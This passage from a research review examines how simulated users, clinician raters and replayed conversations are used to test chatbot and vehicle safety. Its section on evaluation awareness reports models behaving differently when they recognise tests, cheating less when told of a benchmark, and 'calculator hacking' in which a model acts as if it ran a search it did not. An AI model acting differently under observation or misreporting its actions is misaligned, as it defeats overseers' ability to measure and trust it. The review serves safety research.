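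For the scoring, six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians read each conversation, and all three agreed on 336 of the 450 ratings. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two clinicians disagreed 17% of the time. If they had assigned the same mix of ratings at random, they would have disagreed about 72% of the time, so alpha is 0.77.

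The main judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the clinicians' majority view with an alpha of 0.81. This doesn't show that it rates better than a clinician, since a majority view is less erratic than one person's. When the researchers treated GPT-4o as another rater, the overall alpha was 0.76, almost the same as for the clinicians alone. GPT-4o rated the chatbots as having failed to confirm the user's risk in half of the conversations.

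The results are less reassuring for the most serious failures. The judge missed between 15% and 23% of clinicians' "high potential for harm" ratings, depending on the model used. When clinicians disagreed with each other, they were most often split between "high potential for harm" and "best practice", partly because the answer to a single question can move a rating from one extreme to the other.

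High agreement also doesn't show that the standard is right. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained on the same scoring guide. Platformer reported that OpenAI's own panel of physicians and psychologists disagreed as much as 29% of the time about whether chatbot replies were desirable.

Agreement was weaker in another test, SIM-VAIL, which Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions*. Its simulated users have one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed. On a general rating of how concerning a reply was, the correlation was only 0.41 between two clinicians and 0.49 between a clinician and the judge. The judge's ratings were about as consistent with clinicians' ratings as those were with each other,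 but consistency was fairly low in both cases.

### Realism and disclosure

In the VERA-MH study, the median clinician rating was 4 out of 5 for how realistically the simulated users presented their problems and 3 out of 5 for how they communicated. The clinicians' main complaint was repetition, which the developers have since tried to fix.

The simulated users often failed to disclose their thoughts in the way their instructions required. Clinicians rated the level of disclosure as low, moderate or high, and their ratings matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time. If the three levels were equally common in the instructions, random ratings would match 33% of the time. Most mismatches were by one level, but this is still a serious weakness because people who only hint at suicidal thoughts are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise. A good score could therefore mean that the simulated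 users disclosed their thoughts too openly.

SIM-VAIL's simulated users seemed more realistic, with an average rating of 4.15 out of 5. But it isn't clear what clinicians should compare a simulated user with. Belli and colleagues point out that clinicians may know therapy sessions best, and people are usually much more direct with chatbots than in therapy.

Some researchers check only that the simulated user follows its instructions. For *Lost in Delusion* (2026), for example, two researchers trained in clinical psychology rated individual messages for distress and delusional content. Other researchers base their simulated users on better evidence about people. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) based six personas partly on a Singaporean study that reconstructed the lives of people who had died by suicide. This makes the personas' circumstances more credible,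 but such a study can't show how these people would have written to a chatbot.

Comparisons with people suggest that simulated users disclose too readily. In *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026), the simulated clients revealed their problems sooner and in a more orderly way than people playing the same role. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with the users in 1,000 real chatbot conversations. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while models instructed to act as users wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users also disclosed more about their lives and expressed joy more often. Only 62 of the real conversations were about mental health, and the researchers excluded conversations labelled toxic, so the sample probably includes few people in crisis.

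### A simulation checked with 1,101 people

In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) tested whether simulated conversations could predict people's reactions outside a crisis. They studied 14 ways a chatbot can seem human, such as showing empathy or referring to itself as "I". Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four chatbots, and judge models labelled most of the behaviours. The most common behaviours in all four chatbots were building a relationship with the user and saying "I". Nine of the 14 behaviours first appeared after the opening turn at least half the time, so single-question tests would often have missed them.

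The researchers then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro two sets of instructions, one to make it often behave in human-like ways and one to make it rarely do so. They used the simulated conversations to confirm that the two versions differed. Then 1,101 adults each talked to one randomly assigned version for 10 to 20 minutes.

People rated the first version as more human-like, at 4.0 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for the other. A randomly chosen user of the first version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the other about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The researchers also measured how far people's written descriptions treated the chatbot as a person. The equivalent figure for that measure was only 52%, close to the 50% expected if the versions didn't differ, although the difference was statistically significant.

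This is good evidence that the behaviours counted in the simulation affect how human a chatbot seems. It is much weaker evidence that the simulation can detect differences between ordinary chatbots, because the researchers designed the two versions to be very different. The study also doesn't measure harm. Thinking of a chatbot as human after one conversation is very different from depending on it, and the participants weren't selected for being vulnerable.

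### Evidence from real conversations

Most tests involving delusions use invented users. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) has 16 scripted cases of 12 turns each, while *SimAI* (2026) simulates how a vulnerable user changes over a long conversation. The failures *SimAI* found resemble those found by experts playing vulnerable users, but the paper leaves open whether they would occur with real vulnerable users.

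*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers selected 589 excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved in a relevant way, mostly by doing something harmful. They then showed newer models the conversation up to each of the user's messages and had them write the next reply.

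Delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, appeared in 86.2% of the original replies tested for it and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, answered the same messages again, only 50.3% of its replies showed the behaviour.

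*DelusionEval* uses real users' words, but those users can't respond to what the new model writes. Replayed road users in driving tests have the same limitation. The next test goes back to the original transcript, so *DelusionEval* can't show whether a better reply would have calmed someone down. The study also didn't run simulated users alongside the real excerpts, so it can't show how accurately such users can be simulated.

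*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff et al., 2026) combined standard benchmarks with an audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. The lead author works for the company that makes Ash. In a random sample of 600 conversations, clinicians found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had provided crisis resources in all six. The researchers calculate that Ash failed to provide needed crisis resources in at most 0.5% of all conversations, but most of those conversations involved no such risk. For the conversations that did, six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 46%.

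The full audit is more informative. Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations about suicide or self-harm that a separate safety filter had missed, and Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of them. One user had invented a colour code for levels of risk, with black meaning "intensely thinking of it". The filter didn't react when the user later mentioned only the code. Someone writing personas would be unlikely to think of such a code.

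The audit can't validate the benchmarks, which used written questions rather than simulated users and measured different things. No study appears to have compared how often a chatbot fails with simulated people in crisis and with similar real people.

### The ethics of leaving people out

The ethical case for simulation is strongest before release, when the alternative is exposing vulnerable people to an untested chatbot. Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that simulation lets researchers test ideas that would be unethical to test on people. Using actors or experts avoids some of the danger, but the work can still be distressing. *DistressBench* (2026) acknowledges this burden on the professionals who wrote its conversations. It also warns that a high score doesn't justify releasing a chatbot as a mental health product.

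Leaving real people out of safety tests raises ethical problems too. Liu and colleagues warn that simulations can turn marginalised groups into caricatures and lead to false conclusions. If a developer releases a chatbot because of such a conclusion, vulnerable people face the danger anyway, without having agreed to take part in a test.

Once a chatbot is in use, developers can learn from existing conversations, so the need to avoid exposing people to risk in tests no longer justifies relying on simulation alone. Privacy is still a problem. Moore and colleagues withheld their longer excerpts because they couldn't reliably remove everything that might identify the users.

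### What developers report

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish results from conversations designed to test how their models respond to self-harm. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 has a section on mental health tests with "adversarial" simulated users. In the earlier GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI explained that its offline tests focus on near-worst cases, often very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models. Failure rates from these tests therefore don't predict how often ordinary users will encounter problems. OpenAI estimates that from live conversations.

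In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of its multi-turn scenarios about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic also tests whether its models can recover when a real conversation has already become worrying.

Results can also depend on the product. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm had worsened in some ways. It dealt with this largely by changing the standing instructions on claude.ai, its own chat service. Another company's app built on the same model wouldn't automatically have those instructions. VERA-MH and SIM-VAIL normally test the model without an app's extra safeguards, so they may make the app look less safe than it is.

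### Simulated children

*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) used a language model to play a child aged 7 to 11 who asked follow-up questions for five turns. Three people rated 100 of the questions and found 70% clearly child-like, 26% slightly off and 4% not child-like.

That checks how the questions read, but not whether the model understands the answers as a child would. Like the simulated patients in the Oxford trial, a simulated child may know too much, and recognize a misleading answer that a real eight-year-old would believe. According to *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (2026), no systematic research exists on how to use data from real children to build age-specific abilities into a simulated child.

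Teenagers are also a recent addition to these tests. VERA-MH's original ten personas were all adults, and OpenAI first included dedicated tests for users under 18 in its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6.

### Long relationships

A VERA-MH conversation lasts at most 30 turns, and the chatbot has no memory of earlier conversations. SIM-VAIL stops after ten turns. By contrast, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), the source of *DelusionEval*'s excerpts, covers the logs of 19 people who had exchanged an average of about 20,000 messages each with chatbots.

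The length of a conversation can affect safety, so a short test can understate how often a model fails. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts, a model failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time after a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%.

Some harms also arise from the user's relationship with the chatbot. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who had a panic attack when the site was unavailable. Other users were upset when a companion forgot their shared history or changed personality after an update. A judge that reads one conversation at a time can't detect these problems, because every reply can be harmless.

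Researchers have begun to simulate longer relationships. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) runs 60 sessions between a simulated user and a chatbot, inserts a mental health crisis, and checks whether the chatbot follows up later. Sometimes the user claims to be fine but still shows signs of distress. The researchers chose how often this happens and warn against treating that rate as an estimate of what real people do. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (2026) simulates children, adolescents and young adults, and finds that safety can decline as a relationship continues. The chatbots handled openly dangerous behaviour better than emotional dependence.

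Neither simulation can show what months of use do to a person. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Because the study wasn't an experiment and lost almost two-thirds of its participants, it can't rule out other explanations.

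Researchers can run experiments lasting several weeks with ordinary adults. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week randomised experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which the type of conversation and the use of text or voice influenced how emotionally dependent people became. Researchers could repeat the experiment with simulated users and check whether the same differences appear, without exposing anyone to further risk.

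## Safety audits in which the tested model may notice that the user is artificial

A language model may detect from a simulated user's messages that it is in a test, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. If it then behaves differently than it would with a real person, the result won't apply to real use. An automated car, by contrast, normally brakes for a simulated pedestrian even if the pedestrian looks artificial.

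### How an automated audit works

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses simulated conversations to look for misconduct such as deceiving users or helping with harmful requests. An audit starts from a short written scenario. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 built-in ones, including one about sycophancy towards someone in a manic episode. Three models then take part:

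1. The auditor invents the user and the setting, and writes the user's messages.
2. The tested model responds.
3. A judge model scores the transcript.

The auditor can do things that no real user can. According to Anthropic, it can write the tested model's standing instructions, invent tools and their results, and roll the conversation back to try something else. The tested model could therefore recognise the test from an implausible file or tool result as well as from the user's messages.

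Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an audit of this kind, with about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. The judge scored every transcript on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic warns that the scores depend on the mix of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models. An audit can therefore show that a new model deceives simulated users less than the previous one did, but not how often it will deceive real ones.

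### Recognising a test when asked

In an early measurement of evaluation awareness, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models whether an interaction was an evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the answer doesn't show whether a model recognised the test while responding to the original request. The question itself prompts the model to look for signs of a test.

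Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured several forms of awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They gave complete transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They also used monitoring models to check whether GPT-5.2's original reasoning mentioned a test of its alignment or considered how someone would check its work.

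| Conversations | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers how its work is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every test when asked. It relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions, so this result doesn't show how often an artificial user reveals that a conversation is a test. Some of its mistakes in classifying real use as tests were understandable, because they often involved people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

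### Mentioning the test unprompted

In the tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 mentioned a test in its reasoning in only about a quarter of the conversations, although it could afterwards identify almost all of them as tests. In the rest, it may not have noticed, or it may have noticed without saying so. Counting how often a model mentions a test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Unprompted mentions also vary between models and over time. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

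Researchers look for unspoken awareness by examining a model's internal activity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a tool that translates internal activity into text. In one simulated emotional support conversation, the translation described a graded evaluation, although neither the prompts nor the model's replies mentioned grading. The model had apparently recognized the kind of test that developers use to check how a model treats vulnerable users. This example doesn't show how common such recognition is, because the researchers mostly examined conversations that their monitoring had already flagged, from an early version of the model.

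In another method, researchers train a model to add type hints, which are harmless labels in Python code, only when it believes it is in a test. The labels show when the model has recognised a test, even if its output doesn't mention it. Researchers can then check other measures against this known answer, though a model trained to leave such marks may not be typical.

### Whether behaviour changes

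Recognising a test distorts the result only if the model behaves differently because of it. Some experiments suggest that this recognition makes models look safer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites tests in which reasoning about being evaluated made a model take covert actions less often. In an experiment described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, and the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. But suppressing those features could also make a model less wary of harmful requests, so awareness of the test may not explain the whole change.

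Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In some of the Mythos 5.1 transcripts, Anthropic found that the model seemed to realise it was being tested on whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. In others, it seemed to recognise the test and behaved well without ever mentioning it.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, when an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the tests, whereas the usual worry is that models do better in them. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective and telling it an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that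 most often guessed the objective wrongly. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue past a warning.

A small experiment suggests that newer models may respond more strongly to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), a researcher who posts as peralice gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The researcher calls the work very tentative. The added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so Fable 5.2 may have cheated less partly because it took the line as a stated objective.

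How far awareness distorts a test depends on how often the model recognises tests and how much it changes its behaviour when it does. If everything else is equal, the error is

measured failure rate − real failure rate = (q − p)(f₁ − f₀),

where q and p are the shares of tests and of real conversations that the model takes for tests, and f₁ and f₀ are its failure rates when it believes it is in a test and when it doesn't.

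Suppose a model fails 2% of the time when it believes it is being tested and 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises only the 26.8% of tests in which GPT-5.2 mentioned a test, and it mistakes almost no real conversations for tests, its failure rate is 7.9% in the audit and 10% in real use. If it recognises tests as often as GPT-5.2 did when asked, the rates are 2% and 9.6%. Unspoken awareness could therefore distort an audit much more than the awareness that appears in transcripts, though neither would distort it if the model failed equally often whether or not it believed it was being tested.

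These failure rates are often missing for a developer's own models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post by cheema, criticises the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. According to the post, an analysis of the model's internal activity linked evaluation awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The card gives little or no indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much, so a reader can't tell whether to adjust the audit's results up or down.

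### Making the simulated user more convincing

Developers have tried to make audits harder to recognise. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 scenarios and measures against evaluation awareness, including a classifier that flags implausible behaviour by the auditor.

Researchers now often measure realism with a *realism win rate*. A judge model compares a test transcript with a real one and picks the one it thinks is real. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it wrongly picks the test, so 50% means it can't tell them apart. Anthropic found this measure smoother and more reliable than counting how often models mention a test, or asking them afterwards how realistic a transcript was.

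Making the simulated user's messages more natural may not be enough to disguise a test. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a generator whose messages were harder to distinguish from those of real chatbot users. When Petri's auditor used it in tests for sycophancy, the individual messages became more realistic, but the complete transcripts were no harder to identify as tests. The researchers found that the harmful scenarios and the unnatural course of the conversations revealed that they were tests.

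A test of how a model handles a dangerous request has to include one, which most real conversations don't. A real conversation with someone in crisis would also stand out beside a randomly chosen one. A test may therefore have a low win rate partly because the situation it covers is rare. A fairer comparison would pair it with a real conversation of the same kind.

Other methods change more than the wording. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* describes an auditor that drafts several possible actions, asks a copy of the tested model how to make them more like real use, and continues with the most realistic one. This procedure can't remove a clue that the model notices but doesn't mention. A second method, Dish, runs the tested model inside the software it would use as a coding agent. According to Meridian Labs, the non-profit that now develops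 Petri, the standing instructions and tools are then real, while the auditor plays the human user. Together the two methods tripled the realism win rate.

That is useful progress for coding agents, but the user in a Dish audit is still simulated. The approach helps less with conversations about delusions or self-harm, where the user's messages make up most of the test. Even a win rate of 50% would show only that one judge model can't tell tests from real use. The tested model might still tell them apart, particularly if it is more capable than the judge.

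### Replaying real conversations

Developers can avoid simulating the user by replaying real conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations from ChatGPT users who had allowed the company to use their data, and removed identifying information. They cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted several kinds of misbehaviour.

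Replay largely removes the signs of a test. When asked, GPT-5.2 classed 5.12% of its replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for conversations from real use. But as in *DelusionEval*, the user can't react to the new reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

Replay is harder when the model is an agent that changes files or contacts other systems, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results of the agent's actions in coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When that second model had access to the original conversation, the code and past results, the simulation's realism win rate rose from 11.6% to 49.5%.

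### Forecasts checked after release

Williams and colleagues also tested their forecasts directly by comparing them with what models did after release. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and fixed their main forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results. For comparison, they used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave.

Replay and the Challenging Prompts both covered 13 cases in which the rate of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the Challenging Prompts in seven. This favours replay, but 13 cases is a small sample. It also doesn't show that replay predicts better than an audit like Petri's, because the Challenging Prompts don't involve a simulated user.

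Replay did less well when compared with assuming that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, its estimate was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. Replay's estimate was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories those will be.

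The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the software they used for replay and the live service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live service, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The same grading model labelled both the forecasts and the outcomes, so the comparison can't reveal misbehaviour that the grader consistently misses.

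Outside evaluators can't normally replay a company's private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) proposes using public ones instead. In tests by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from 100,000 conversations in the public WildChat collection were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a rare one, but not to certify a low failure rate.

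Replay is also poor at finding very rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including a case. New abilities may lead people to use a model in ways that older conversations don't cover. An auditor can create such situations deliberately, but these scenarios don't show how often the failure would occur, and the tested model may recognise them as a test.

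## What the cases share and how to validate a simulated human

Researchers have compared simulated humans with real ones far more thoroughly in some of the eight cases than in others.

| Case | Role | Comparison with people | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Counterpart | Crossing decisions, mostly in virtual reality | CARLA's pedestrian makes the test too hard at close range and too easy at long range |
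| UN Regulation 157 | Benchmark driver | Replays of 38 near-crashes | One model brakes too late, the other probably too early |
| Waymo's reference drivers | Benchmark driver | Reactions to other vehicles, but not to pedestrians | Unknown for the Santa Monica collision |
| Dialogue systems | Counterpart | People chose between trained assistants | Too favourable: people didn't notice the improvement |
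| Customer service | Counterpart and judge | Same tasks, same agent | Usually too favourable, but varies by task and group |
| Medical chatbots | Counterpart | Same scenarios, same chatbots | Too favourable |
| Vulnerable users | Counterpart and judge | Clinicians' ratings, but no matched users in crisis | Unknown, though oversharing probably makes risk easier to spot |
| Safety audits | Counterpart and judge | None for the simulated users themselves | Unknown, and could go either way |

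The best comparisons come from conversations that could do little harm and from recordings of past emergencies, so there is least evidence where a wrong result could do the most damage.

The existing comparisons are hard to set side by side because each project used its own measure. In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in social science research that uses language models to simulate people, and propose a standard set of tests.

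### What simulated people leave out

Simulated people tend to vary too little. In the Oxford trial, the ten simulated patients for a given scenario and chatbot nearly all made the same choice about care, and every run of Waymo's ReD model represents the same driver. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which language models' answers varied less than people's, and one in which models speaking for a social group sounded more like outsiders' idea of the group than like its members. A simulation with too little variety can get the average right and still miss failures in a safety test, because failures often affect a minority, such as the eight in 100 COMMOTIONS pedestrians who ended up dangerously close to the car.

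Simulated people also don't make ordinary human mistakes, although they make others. The simulated patients in the Oxford trial lost information, but not in the same scenarios as people did. Simulated people can also be too consistent. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used language models to predict the results of a large experiment on climate messages. Belief in climate change and action on it were almost unrelated among the real participants, with a correlation of 0.11, but the correlation was 0.39 among participants simulated by GPT-4o-mini. A simulated patient with the same fault would act on any chatbot advice it believed, which real patients often don't.

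The simulation also often starts too late, so it leaves out what people do before the critical moment. Waymo's NIEON model starts at the speed of the car it takes over, and replayed conversations start from a transcript that a different chatbot helped shape.

The effect of a fault depends on the simulated human's role. A counterpart who never makes mistakes makes the test easier for the system, whereas a benchmark driver with the same fault makes it harder to pass. Lack of variety is a serious fault in a counterpart, but a benchmark driver can reasonably represent a single standard.

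### Four levels of validation

Researchers can check a simulated human at four levels:

1. **Single behaviours.** Does the simulated person do a particular thing, such as brake or answer a question, as people do?
2. **Distributions of behaviour.** Does a group of simulated people show the same mix of behaviour as a group of real ones?
3. **Outcomes.** Does the tested system fail as often with simulated people as with real ones?
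4. **Decisions.** Would the simulated results lead to the same choice as human results, for instance about which version of a system is better or whether it is safe enough to release?

A simulation can get single behaviours right without getting the mix right. Physicians can find every line a simulated patient says plausible even if all the simulated patients tell the same story. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of driver models that a simulated driver can follow a human-like path without reacting to anyone.

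Combinations of traits are especially easy to get wrong. Suppose 10% of real users write vaguely and 10% give up easily. A simulator that assigns the two traits independently gives both to 1% of its simulated users, but the real share could be anywhere from zero to 10%. The system may well fail most often with people who have both traits.

A realistic mix of behaviour doesn't guarantee accurate outcomes. In the customer-service study with 451 people, the simulator that behaved most like those people did not have the lowest calibration error. A likeness score averages many features, while success may depend on one of them, such as whether the customer gives an order number.

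Small errors can also seriously distort results if they fall unevenly. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a language model's labels were 90% accurate, yet an analysis that relied on them was off by about 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the errors are related to what the researcher is studying. For example, if a simulator overestimates success for speakers of one dialect by five points and underestimates it for speakers of another by five, its average error is zero, but its estimate of the difference between them is off by 10 points.

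Simulated outcomes can be fairly accurate and still lead to the wrong decision. Suppose two versions of an agent succeed with 62% and 65% of real users, and a simulator estimates 64% and 63%. Each estimate is off by only two points, but a developer who relied on them would release the worse version.

Li and Ji tested this problem, mainly using data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in a randomised test of 11 climate messages. They compared three language models' predictions of each person's answers with those of two standard regression models. The language models' errors in predicting individual answers were only 1.07 times as large as the regression models', but their errors in estimating the effect of a message were 2.10 times as large. An effect is the difference between people who saw a message and people who didn't, so prediction errors distort it only when they differ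 between the two groups.

A more realistic simulation can estimate effects less accurately. When Li and Ji gave the models examples of answers from similar people, the models predicted individual answers more accurately than with any other method, but the errors in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. A different prompt that had the model reason from a theory of how values shape behaviour reduced those errors in eight of the nine, but a developer who selected prompts by realism would not reliably have picked it. The three models were small and are now old, so the error sizes may not apply to current ones. The result is still a good reason to test differences between versions directly.

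Agreement with known human findings can also mislead if a simulator finds effects where people show none. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of 156 published experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A developer who used such a simulator to compare two versions would often see an improvement that wasn't there.

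The levels aren't strictly ordered, because a simulator can rank agents correctly and still misjudge how often each one fails. Validation by testers checks only the ranking, so it can't support a claim that a system rarely harms people.

### A driver model that crashed in replays

*A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) proposes checking what a simulated driver does before measuring how closely it matches a person. The paper is about automated cars that plan by predicting how nearby drivers will respond, but the same check would suit a simulated driver in a safety test.

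The check has two stages. The *tactical* stage sorts the model's behaviour into manoeuvres, such as changing lane, following the car ahead, colliding or leaving the road. The *operational* stage compares the model's timing and safety margins with those of human drivers, but only for manoeuvres that people also perform.

Siebinga and colleagues tried this on a model that assumes a driver balances four aims: keeping a preferred speed, staying in lane, staying on the road and avoiding other vehicles. The model learns from a recording of a driver how much weight that driver gives each aim. The researchers used 5,581 changes to the left lane from highD, the German motorway recordings. The learning procedure failed on 2,302 of these and produced a simulated driver from each of the other 3,279. The researchers put each simulated driver back into the situation it had learned from and gave it perfect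 knowledge of where the surrounding vehicles would go.

| What the simulated driver did | Share |
|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the real driver had | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the vehicle ahead | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

In 41.7% of the replays, the simulated driver crashed or left the road. No real driver had done either, and the conditions were almost as favourable to the model as possible.

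Many of the collisions happened because the model measured danger by distance alone. When a real driver moved into a lane close to another car, the learning procedure could fit that behavior only by modeling the driver as someone who cared little about collisions. The simulated driver then stayed in its own lane and ran into the vehicle in front.

The average distance from the human path could have hidden this. If a simulated car drifts a little sideways and hits a car in the next lane, the error may be small in metres, but the model has predicted a crash that didn't happen.

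There were further problems at the operational stage. Among simulated drivers that did change lane, the average inverse time to collision at the moment of crossing was 0.47 per second, compared with 0.19 for people. Those values correspond to times to collision of about 2.1 and 5.3 seconds.

The model planned only a fifth of a second ahead and learned each driver's priorities from a single lane change, so the 41.7% is weak evidence about driver models in general. The order of the two stages is a more useful lesson, and it would work for conversations too. A researcher could first check whether simulated patients seek care, give up or hide a symptom as often as real patients do, and only then compare how the two groups write.

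### When changing the system changes the simulated person

When developers compare two versions of a system in simulation, they assume that both versions meet the same user. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that this assumption may be wrong.

Lin and colleagues give the example of two health coaching chatbots tested on a simulated 30-year-old man. One chatbot discusses exercise in technical terms, and the other keeps it general. The language model playing the man fills in whatever its instructions leave out so that the conversation makes sense. It may therefore play a serious athlete with the technical chatbot and a less active man with the general one. If the second user is more satisfied, the general chatbot may be better, or that user may be easier to please. They call this change in the simulated user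 *user drift*.

In a randomised trial with people, the average result for version a is

Σ P(x) × E(Y | a, x),

where x stands for the kind of person, P(x) for how common that kind is, and E(Y | a, x) for the average result when such a person uses version a. In the simulation, the average is

Σ P(x | a) × E(Y | a, x).

The mix of people now depends on the version they are testing.

Suppose athletes are satisfied 60% of the time and inactive men 80% of the time, whichever chatbot they use. The technical chatbot leads the model to play an athlete in 70% of conversations, and the general one in 20%. Simulated satisfaction is then 66% with the technical chatbot (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 80%) and 76% with the general one, a 10-point difference even though both chatbots satisfy each type of user equally well.

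To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user about something the chatbot can't have changed, such as race or citizenship. If the answers differ between versions, so do the simulated people. They measure the difference by

½ Σ |P(z | version 1) − P(z | version 2)|,

where z is each possible answer. The result is 0 if the answers have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. In the example, asking the men whether they are athletes would give 0.5.

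The researchers ran two types of experiment with several language models. In one, simulated people answered a political survey question after reading a leading statement. In the other, they talked to an assistant instructed to praise or criticise a book or film. Most of the models drifted substantially, although the two smallest and oldest drifted very little in the film experiment.

The proposed remedy is to ask the simulated user for more details after each version, pick one set of answers at random, and add it to the user's description for both versions. This reduced drift in many models, but not all. In the survey, adding general details such as region, income and education at first increased drift in several models. Asking questions closely related to the topic worked better.

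More detail in the description of a simulated person can cause a different problem. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) reports that simulated people give too much weight to whatever the description mentions.

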